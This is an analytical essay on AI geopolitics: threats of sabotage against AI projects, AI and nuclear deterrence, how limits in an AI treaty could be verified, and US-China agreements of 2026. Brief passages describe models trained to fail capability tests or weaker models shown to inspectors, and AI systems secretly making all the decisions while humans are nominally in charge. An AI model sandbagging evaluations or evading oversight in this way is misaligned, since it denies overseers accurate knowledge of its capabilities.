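3. Rivals respond in stages. They could begin with protests and demands for access, move on to covert interference with training, and attack the data centres openly if nothing else worked.
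4. Because the state expects this response, it avoids the recursion or accepts limits that its rivals can check.

MAD deters a state from using weapons it is free to own, whereas MAIM would deter a state from developing the technology at all. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which relied on disruption instead of retaliation.

MAIM also requires better judgement about timing than MAD does. A government can carry out its threat under MAD after an attack has happened, but under MAIM it has to act on a forecast, because it may be too late once a rival has superintelligence.

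Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to be stable mainly because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Protecting all this would take years and slow the project down. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

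Supporters of mutual sabotage threats hope these can prevent a reckless bid for dominance for some years, until states have agreed on inspections and other checks. A government has little reason to open its data centres to a rival today, but it might if it expected an attack otherwise.

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't try to preserve its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't want another war and doubted that the public would accept such an attack. This is only partial evidence against MAIM, because the United States was then the leader and had less to fear than a state about to fall hopelessly behind.

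### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to the proposal on the grounds that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well continue and hope the programme survives. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, also thinks sabotage would do too little damage to deter a determined state.

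A simple calculation shows when they are right. Let V be the value of winning, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any further cost to the victim beyond losing the prize. If giving up is worth 0, racing is worth

(1 − s)V − sC.

So racing pays as long as s is less than V / (V + C). Suppose winning is worth 100.

| Further cost of sabotage to the victim | Racing pays if the chance of successful sabotage is below |
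|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |

If a sabotaged state loses only the prize it was racing for, it will be deterred from racing only if it is certain to fail. But it usually also loses money it could have saved by stopping early. Threatening military retaliation as well would increase its potential losses, but would also put the state making the threat in more danger.

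Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the rival carried on. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose a less dangerous way to develop AI if its opponents reserved the harshest sabotage for a recursion. A state that ignored several warnings would also have made its intentions clear. These are good reasons to think sabotage could slow a project or reveal something about it, but weaker evidence that the threat alone would prevent one.

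### Lines that nobody can see

If AI does half of a company's research this year, then 80%, then 95%, no single step looks much worse than the last. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that a rival could name the point at which it would attack. Nuclear powers don't have this problem when they deter an attack, because they can accept a rival owning missiles and threaten to retaliate only if it launches them.

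Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a full recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. A recursion might also be less obvious than a blackout. A company could keep a few researchers nominally in charge while its AI systems made all the decisions, and a spy might struggle to detect this.

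Abecassis fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. With better access to each other's projects, states could also set more precise limits. An earlier line would leave more time to react, but it would be harder to agree on because it would forbid more ordinary research.

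Poor visibility could also lead a state to attack too soon. Rehman and colleagues warn about this. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten governments even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This is mostly fair, but a government that adopts sabotage as its policy will prepare for it, and prepared forces make it easier to act on a bad report.

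### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage might fail even if a state knew what to attack. Developers might spread training across many smaller sites, move it to protected sites or rebuild what they lost. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this would be slow and expensive today. But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to start, which is why states are not supposed to protect their projects too heavily under MAIM.

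MAIM requires each side to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed, whereas nuclear strategists usually advise protecting the weapons that matter most. Mueller notes that this exposure would be hard to arrange in the United States, which has many data centres, most of them owned by private companies.

Some critics, including Frelinger and Mueller, would rather make AI projects resilient enough that attacking them would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. If superintelligence would be decisive, China would fear a well-protected American project, so resilience alone could make an early attack more likely.

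Theft may be more attractive than sabotage. A state that steals a leading model's weights narrows the gap without destroying anything, and the victim is less likely to start a war over it. But theft also spreads the most dangerous models.

### War over a data centre

A cyberattack on an American AI project could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear strategy allowed a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that the risk of nuclear war is worse than the risk of American domination.

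Their choice would depend on how sure they were that an American project would lead to domination. Suppose they think the chance is 50%, and that sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the project. Sabotage then reduces the chance of domination by 30 percentage points. If they consider nuclear war five times as bad as domination, sabotage is worthwhile only if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below 6%. If they consider the two equally bad, they could accept a chance of up to 30%. But if they think the project has only a 5% chance of leading to domination, and war is five times as bad, the limit is 0.6%.

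This makes the threat less believable than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. They expect intelligence agencies to understand the stakes, and the analysts may do so. But as Winter-Levy says, governments know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas they can only guess at life under a rival's superintelligence. A leader would need great confidence in those guesses to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

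A threat of small, covert interference is much easier to believe, and MAIM would begin with that kind of interference. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the victim needn't be able to identify the attacker, since the project suffers either way. But interference works as a warning only if the victim knows who was behind it and why. An unexplained failure in training may look like an ordinary fault, or the victim might blame the wrong country.

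Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion, and that stopping it would be self-defence. The same attack could be coercion or self-defence, depending on whether the targeted project really was a bid for dominance, and the attacker might not know whether it was.

The leader may also want to attack. Mueller, citing a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, notes that a state that had already developed AGI might strike its rivals to preserve its advantage. Such a preventive attack would reverse the roles in MAIM, with the leader attacking the trailing state. The trailing state's data centres are also vulnerable, and the leader might be better at attacking them.

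Mueller is fairly optimistic that states can avoid this. For it to happen, AI would have to give leaders a reason to attack, and ordinary deterrence would have to fail. Large attacks would risk war with a nuclear power, and that risk has discouraged such attacks for 80 years. China may also prefer to let American companies make the discoveries and then copy them, in which case it would not want to destroy their work. Mueller worries more about small attacks. If an attempt has almost no downside for the attacker, even a poor chance of success won't discourage it.

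The Lowy Institute article is bleaker. It describes the United States and China as already in the "suicide region", where each has a reason to launch an unfinished AGI before the other can, and the threat of shared destruction restrains neither country.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a race is pointless if rivals can stop anyone from finishing it. That argument holds while the projects are far from complete. But when a project is almost finished, a state that expects sabotage soon has a reason to skip the remaining safety tests and finish before it happens. The threat might then cause the recklessness it was supposed to prevent, which is a good argument for agreeing on limits early.

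The United States could also reject MAIM altogether. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They admit this is risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. The strategy would keep an American victory possible, which some Americans would be reluctant to give up.

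### Finding submarines and launchers

The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is strongest if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. More accurate weapons already threaten missiles in silos, so the main question is whether superintelligence could also threaten weapons that survive by hiding.

The Modern War Institute essay says AI might find submarines by picking out tiny changes in water temperature or a faint wake from a vast amount of data. Winter-Levy adds that AI could combine data from sonar, satellite radar and sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. Fleets of underwater drones could gather more data.

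He doubts that this would be enough. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound bends and scatters underwater. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender could add to the confusion by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

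Mobile launchers on land are more exposed. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting through such material. AI would only need to narrow the search to an area small enough for an attacker to cover with nuclear warheads. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, including netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, which would work even for a country whose own AI was far behind.

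An attacker would also need to find nearly everything at once. The table shows the chance of destroying every target, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If failures tend to happen together, for example because one kind of decoy fools the whole system, complete success is more likely than the table shows. But a failed attack would leave much more of the arsenal intact.

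Fearon thinks no AI could estimate these chances reliably, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal. A president would have to trust a system that had never done the job. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, but agrees the problem is extremely hard.

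An attacker might settle for less than complete success. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, but American policy has long rested on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, so preparing to limit the damage is worthwhile. If a country has 300 warheads and AI raises the share an attacker can destroy from 80% to 98%, the number that survive falls from 60 to 6. The difference would matter most to a leader who thought nuclear war was about to start anyway.

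### Missile defence and the order to fire

Missile defence has to stop whatever survives. Lalwani explains that a defender has less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict the warheads' paths and help tell them from decoys. But it would need good data about the decoys, and an enemy could hide its decoys or behave misleadingly during missile tests. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors.

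Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defense system, costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's country before a war.

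Attacks on command networks are harder to assess. AI is already useful for finding software flaws, and a cyberattack that only delayed an order to retaliate could give the attacker time to hit more missiles. But nuclear powers use several separate networks and some very old equipment. An attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a target that discovered the test might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

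Retaliation may not need a living leader to order it. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure its missiles could be launched if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

Fearon and Winter-Levy argue convincingly that AI is unlikely to disarm Russia, which has many weapons of different kinds and a long history of protecting them. Their argument is weaker for small arsenals, which are easier to attack because there are fewer places to search. Fearon accepts that his argument would fail against an AI that could control people's minds. He considers such an AI fanciful, and it would pose more serious problems for a government than the safety of its missiles.

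### If AI moves faster than the defenders

Nuclear powers usually have time to respond when their weapons become easier to find. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the greatest danger would come if AI improved faster than governments could adapt. A rival would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice new software that got much more out of data the United States already had. The rival's submarines could be exposed for months before it knew.

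Armed forces would also need time to test such a program and plan around it, so a sudden breakthrough wouldn't produce an immediate attack. But the response to a suspected breakthrough could be dangerous, because a worried government might build more warheads, keep its launchers moving or let junior officers fire without orders from the top. North Korea suggested in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

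AI may help states hide their nuclear weapons as much as it helps them find those of others. The Modern War Institute essay describes how underwater drones could imitate missile submarines and how false images could be inserted into satellite feeds. If no government could trust its surveillance, a first strike would look riskier, but so would relying on an existing arsenal. States might be less likely to attack but more likely to build more weapons.

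Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. If Russia wrongly concluded that an American system could find all its submarines, it might prepare to fire early, just as it might if the system really could. He therefore advises the American government not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, though he admits that companies looking for investment have reasons to exaggerate it.

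Kreps thinks this same uncertainty makes the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, because states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She concludes that moving through it quickly would leave less time for mistakes, provided that rivals could follow each other's progress through test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when rivals' uncertainty about each other's intentions and forces contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

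Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the same collection. He thinks speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and governments can't keep up. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which left a long period of uncertainty that going faster could shorten. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, going faster would save little time and leave almost none for making AI safe.

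Kreps's condition is also hard to meet, since states in a race usually want to hide what they have. And knowing the balance of forces doesn't always prevent a crisis. American satellites had disproved the missile gap by 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis.

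## What a limit on AI could count and check

Some strategists see threats of sabotage as a stopgap until states can agree on limits to AI and check them. The United States and Russia learned over several decades to check limits on nuclear weapons, mainly by counting large objects the weapons need, such as silos. AI models also have physical requirements, including chips, buildings and electricity.

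### How inspectors counted warheads

New START capped deployed warheads, most of which sit out of sight inside missiles. Satellites can find silos, bomber bases and submarines in port, so the two countries tied the warheads to missiles and bombers, and the missiles and bombers to declared places. The checks had four main parts:

1. Twice a year, each country sent the other a list of its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own serial number.
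2. Between lists, each country notified the other of changes, such as a missile moving to another base. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.
3. Each country used satellites to photograph the declared places and look for undeclared ones.
4. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and compared what they found with the lists.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. Covers hid the warheads' shape, which is secret. If the hosts said an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

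The treaty allowed ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, which can be enough to catch widespread cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly adds warheads to a share f of them. If inspectors open ten missiles a year at random, the chance that they find at least one overloaded missile that year is about 1 − (1 − f)^10.

| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | Chance of discovery within one year | Chance of discovery within two years |
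|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 40% | 64% |
| 80 | 89% | 99% |

A country could probably get away with a little cheating for a while, but that would hardly change the balance. Cheating enough to matter would be very risky.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well verification systems have worked for treaties limiting American and Russian weapons, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

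Weaker systems did fail. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite their inspections. Governments responded by giving the inspectors much stronger powers to look for undeclared sites.

When Russia suspended its part in New START, it stopped sending recordings of the signals from its missile tests. The Americans still had satellites and other intelligence, which led them to think Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead cap. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases soon. It suggests that countries could instead agree to use government or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and track bombers. That would be useful, but as under SALT I, the satellites couldn't count the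 warheads inside a missile.

### What nobody counted

No treaty between the two countries has let either side count all of the other's warheads. More than half of the American stockpile is in storage, so New START's inspectors never counted those warheads. Inspectors could see the remains of silos and bombers, but no treaty let them watch the other side take its warheads apart.

Warheads are hard to count and check, partly because they are small enough to store in an ordinary bunker, and partly because an inspector who measured one closely enough to prove it was real might learn how to build one.

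The treaties worked reasonably well anyway, because a warhead in storage can't reach another continent without a missile or bomber. A limit doesn't need to count the most dangerous object if that object is useless without something bigger. Model weights are even easier to hide than warheads, but a developer needs chips to run them.

### Five possible units

A treaty on AI could limit several different things, and each would leave gaps.

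| Unit | What outsiders can see | What a developer can hide | What escapes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output of a few factories, large shipments | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad | Faster chips, better software |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | What the chips inside are doing | Training spread over many small sites |
| Training compute | An upper limit, worked out from the number of chips | A training run disguised as ordinary business | More efficient training, compute used after training |
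| Capability | Results of tests | A stronger model, or poor results on purpose | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Uses | Commercial products, some accidents | Most military and intelligence work | The same model doing a different job |

Chips are the most promising thing for a limit on AI to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares them with uranium. Both are physical goods that are hard to produce, and ambitious projects need large amounts of them. A government can detect large concentrations of chips, count the chips and stop others from buying them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

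Physics sets a rough minimum for the uranium in a bomb, but no fixed number of chips makes an AI model dangerous. Faster chips also replace older ones every year or two, while a kilogram of uranium stays the same. A treaty that counted chips without rating their speed would repeat the mistake of counting launchers while both sides added warheads to each missile.

Chips are also fairly easy to move. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case from February 2025, when Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. The men had allegedly misled the American suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, about where the servers were going.

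Large data centres are much harder to move or hide, but two identical buildings may be used for different work. One could be used to train a new model and the other to answer customers' questions, and a company can switch a building from one job to the other without any change visible from space.

To limit training, a treaty could instead cap the number of operations used to train a single model:

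operations = chips × operations per second for each chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a developer uses 40% of that capacity. The developer would reach a cap of 10^26 operations in 29 days with 100,000 chips, but would need almost eight years with 1,000. Inspectors could therefore ignore small groups of chips at first and watch the large ones. They would still need a rule for adding up related training runs, since a developer could split one large run into several stages and declare each separately.

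A cap on training would also miss improvements made after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better when they use more compute on each answer, so a company could get better results without a larger training run by running the model for longer. A company that is behind could also avoid some of the training through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

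A limit on capability comes closest to restricting what people fear. Baker gives the example of a treaty that could require a company to stop training a model once the model reached a certain score on a test of hacking. But someone has to build at least part of the dangerous system before anyone can measure it. A developer might also train its model to fail the test, or show inspectors a weaker model than its best one. Even if no one cheats, a test can miss abilities that appear later, when users connect the model to better tools.

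*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Researchers are studying the internal workings of AI models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits capability, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits chips, which inspectors can count without understanding what a model has learned.

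Governments can restrict capable models at home. Fortune (2026) reports that access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped completely for several weeks because of American export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. But Washington's legal power over these companies does not extend to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

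Limits on how AI is used are the easiest to agree on but the hardest to check. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and part of a protein design on the same day, with no change in the equipment that an inspector could see. A government could promise never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon, and probably mean it, but satellites could not confirm that it had kept the promise.

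### A cap that weakens every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. To compare models from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years

effective compute = cap × r^t.

The table shows what happens to a cap that stays the same on paper.

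| Years after the agreement | Effective compute if efficiency triples each year | Effective compute if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × cap | 1 × cap |
| 1 | 3 × cap | 6 × cap |
| 2 | 9 × cap | 36 × cap |
| 3 | 27 × cap | 216 × cap |

To hold effective compute steady for three years, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4% of its original level at the slower rate, or 0.5% at the faster one. Inspections would also become harder, because inspectors would have to find small groups of chips they could once ignore. In the earlier example, a hidden group of 1,000 chips needed almost eight years to reach the cap. After three years, it could do equivalent work in 107 days at the slower rate or 13 days at the faster one.

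Improvements in missile accuracy weakened limits on warheads in a similar way, but far more slowly. Press's figures for American missiles imply that a warhead of a given yield became about nine times as effective against silos over nearly four decades.

Nobody knows the rate for AI precisely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, so the total improvement over three years could be anywhere from about 6-fold to 150-fold. A sixfold annual rate is just outside the confidence interval.

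The past rate might also be a poor guide to the rate under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most when developers also use more compute. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once a treaty stopped training runs from growing. But a cap would also give every developer a strong reason to look for savings, and AI systems that help with research might find them faster. A sensible treaty would therefore let a technical body lower the cap regularly without new negotiations. Governments might find that hard to accept, because they would be agreeing to limits they hadn't seen.

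### Could inspectors check chips?

Baker thinks limits on AI could eventually be checked, if governments prepare. He considers only rules on training that uses industrial quantities of specialised chips, and asks whether checking compliance would pose worse problems than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome.

He draws on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Software on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that identifies the model's weights without revealing them. The developer would keep records of the whole training run. Inspectors could then rerun a small part of it on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether the result matched the fingerprint. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

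Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a company had tampered with 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the company owned 100,000 chips or ten million. But sampling can't detect forbidden chips kept in a building the company never declared, which is the same problem the IAEA had in Iraq.

Baker expects three main objections to such a system.

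- **Secrecy.** Companies would worry that inspectors might steal their models or sabotage their equipment. Nuclear inspections raised similar fears, yet the superpowers told each other where their weapons were based, and almost every other country declared its nuclear power stations. Baker thinks secure ways of inspecting chips could reduce the fears about AI to a similar level, but engineers would have to develop them first.
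- **Cost.** His rough calculations suggest that inspections of large data centres would cost no more than those that governments already accept at nuclear sites. The total would also depend on how much the monitoring slowed the chips down.
- **Lack of precedent.** Few laws or institutions exist for this kind of inspection. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the more important long-range ones.

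He argues persuasively that the obstacles would be manageable, but only after work that hasn't been finished. Writing in 2023, he also thought that states would accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they didn't consider AI security as urgent. That may be changing, but neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to open its data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and several co-authors, goes into more technical detail and describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting employees who report violations. Using several methods together makes sense because a government that defeated the chips' security features would still need to keep its engineers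 quiet. But much of this technology doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a state determined to cheat.

### The case against counting

Dodge and Hochberg think applying arms control to AI is a "category error". They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, and that inspectors couldn't cap computing power, model weights, skilled people or electricity. They also expect that only the United States would obey a treaty.

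Dodge and Hochberg are right about people and model weights but less convincing about chips. They favour export controls, which officials can't enforce without knowing where the chips are and who is using them. Still, export controls have the advantage that a government can impose them without its rival's agreement or visits to its rival's territory.

Their historical examples also point to a different problem from the one they emphasise, which is how a government should respond once inspectors find that a rival is cheating. Germany broke the limits in the Treaty of Versailles before the Second World War, and other governments knew about it but did nothing. American complaints about Russian violations ended the INF Treaty without making Russia comply. With AI, governments might have to respond within months.

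Dodge and Hochberg also warn that peaceful cooperation can spread dangerous technology. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, countries shared nuclear equipment and training, some of which was later used in weapons programmes. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if it gave China access to American models or chips in return for inspections, but this would be much less likely if the two countries exchanged only information about chips and data centres.

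### Limits that favour one side

The Baruch Plan shows why even a limit that inspectors could check perfectly might be unacceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons from the plan for AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a new international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. It would send inspectors into every country, and no government could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages, after the system was working.

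To the Soviet Union, this meant opening its territory and giving up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan then broke down, the Americans would have the weapons and the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. Even if the plan succeeded, only the Americans would know from experience how to build a bomb. Moscow proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then deal with inspections. Washington rejected that because the United States would have had to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

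In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further. Better terms might not have saved it, since Stalin distrusted foreign inspectors and had in August 1945 ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But the sequence of the plan's steps gave him a good reason to refuse.

The same problem would arise with chips. Suppose American companies had ten million advanced chips and Chinese companies had three million. A freeze would make the American lead permanent. A common ceiling of ten million would take nothing from American companies at first and would let Chinese companies catch up. A common ceiling of three million would require American companies to give up seven million chips and Chinese companies none. All three limits would be equally easy to check, but each government would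 probably object strongly to at least one.

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants limits on AI partly because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as a way for Beijing to write the rules. The Soviet Union, which was then behind in nuclear weapons, had similar suspicions about the international atomic authority Baruch proposed in 1946.

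Unequal limits are sometimes possible. Japan accepted a smaller navy than America's in 1922 in exchange for an American concession. A trailing country might accept fewer chips if it gained access to the best models, a share of the profits or a credible promise that the leader wouldn't use AI against it. Such a promise would be hard to check for the same reason as any other limit on how AI is used.

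### What anyone had promised by December 2026

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Those who signed included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They said the world didn't yet have the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

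The letter binds nobody, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement in the industry that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, although OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work soon afterwards. The letter's modest request is sensible if Baker is right, because governments can't use inspection methods that nobody has developed.

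The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary too, but its promises are more specific. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to:

- monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking, both during training and in use;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently;
- give a committee of independent board members responsibility for getting problems fixed.

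The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but none accepted a limit on its chips, its training runs or its models' abilities.

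The accord could still help with a later treaty. Outside auditors would practice examining AI companies without leaking their secrets, the sort of limited start Baker recommends. But the auditors would report to the companies' boards, and China has no particular reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company.

The United States and China have promised each other less. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's State Council used almost the same words the next day but called it an AI dialogue. The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to do so again by November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they first met for the dialogue during trade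 talks earlier in September.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful for any future limit on capability. It would also require each country to give up fairly little, because a country can explain how it tests models without revealing the results.

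After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency was vaguer, saying that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange.

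*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The agreement's meaning depends on what counts as human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Even with a clear definition, neither country could see inside the other's command posts to check that it was being followed.

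Trump's position on limits is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

US controls on advanced chips, which China never accepted, are the firmest limit on Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened these controls on 16 November, including for chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. The changes partly close the cloud loophole. Unlike the accord and the dialogue, the controls have the force of law, and they restrict chips, which officials can count.

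It may also make chips harder to count in future. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If they catch up, more of the world's advanced chips will come from factories that American officials can't inspect, and counting chips under a treaty that limits them would require China's help.
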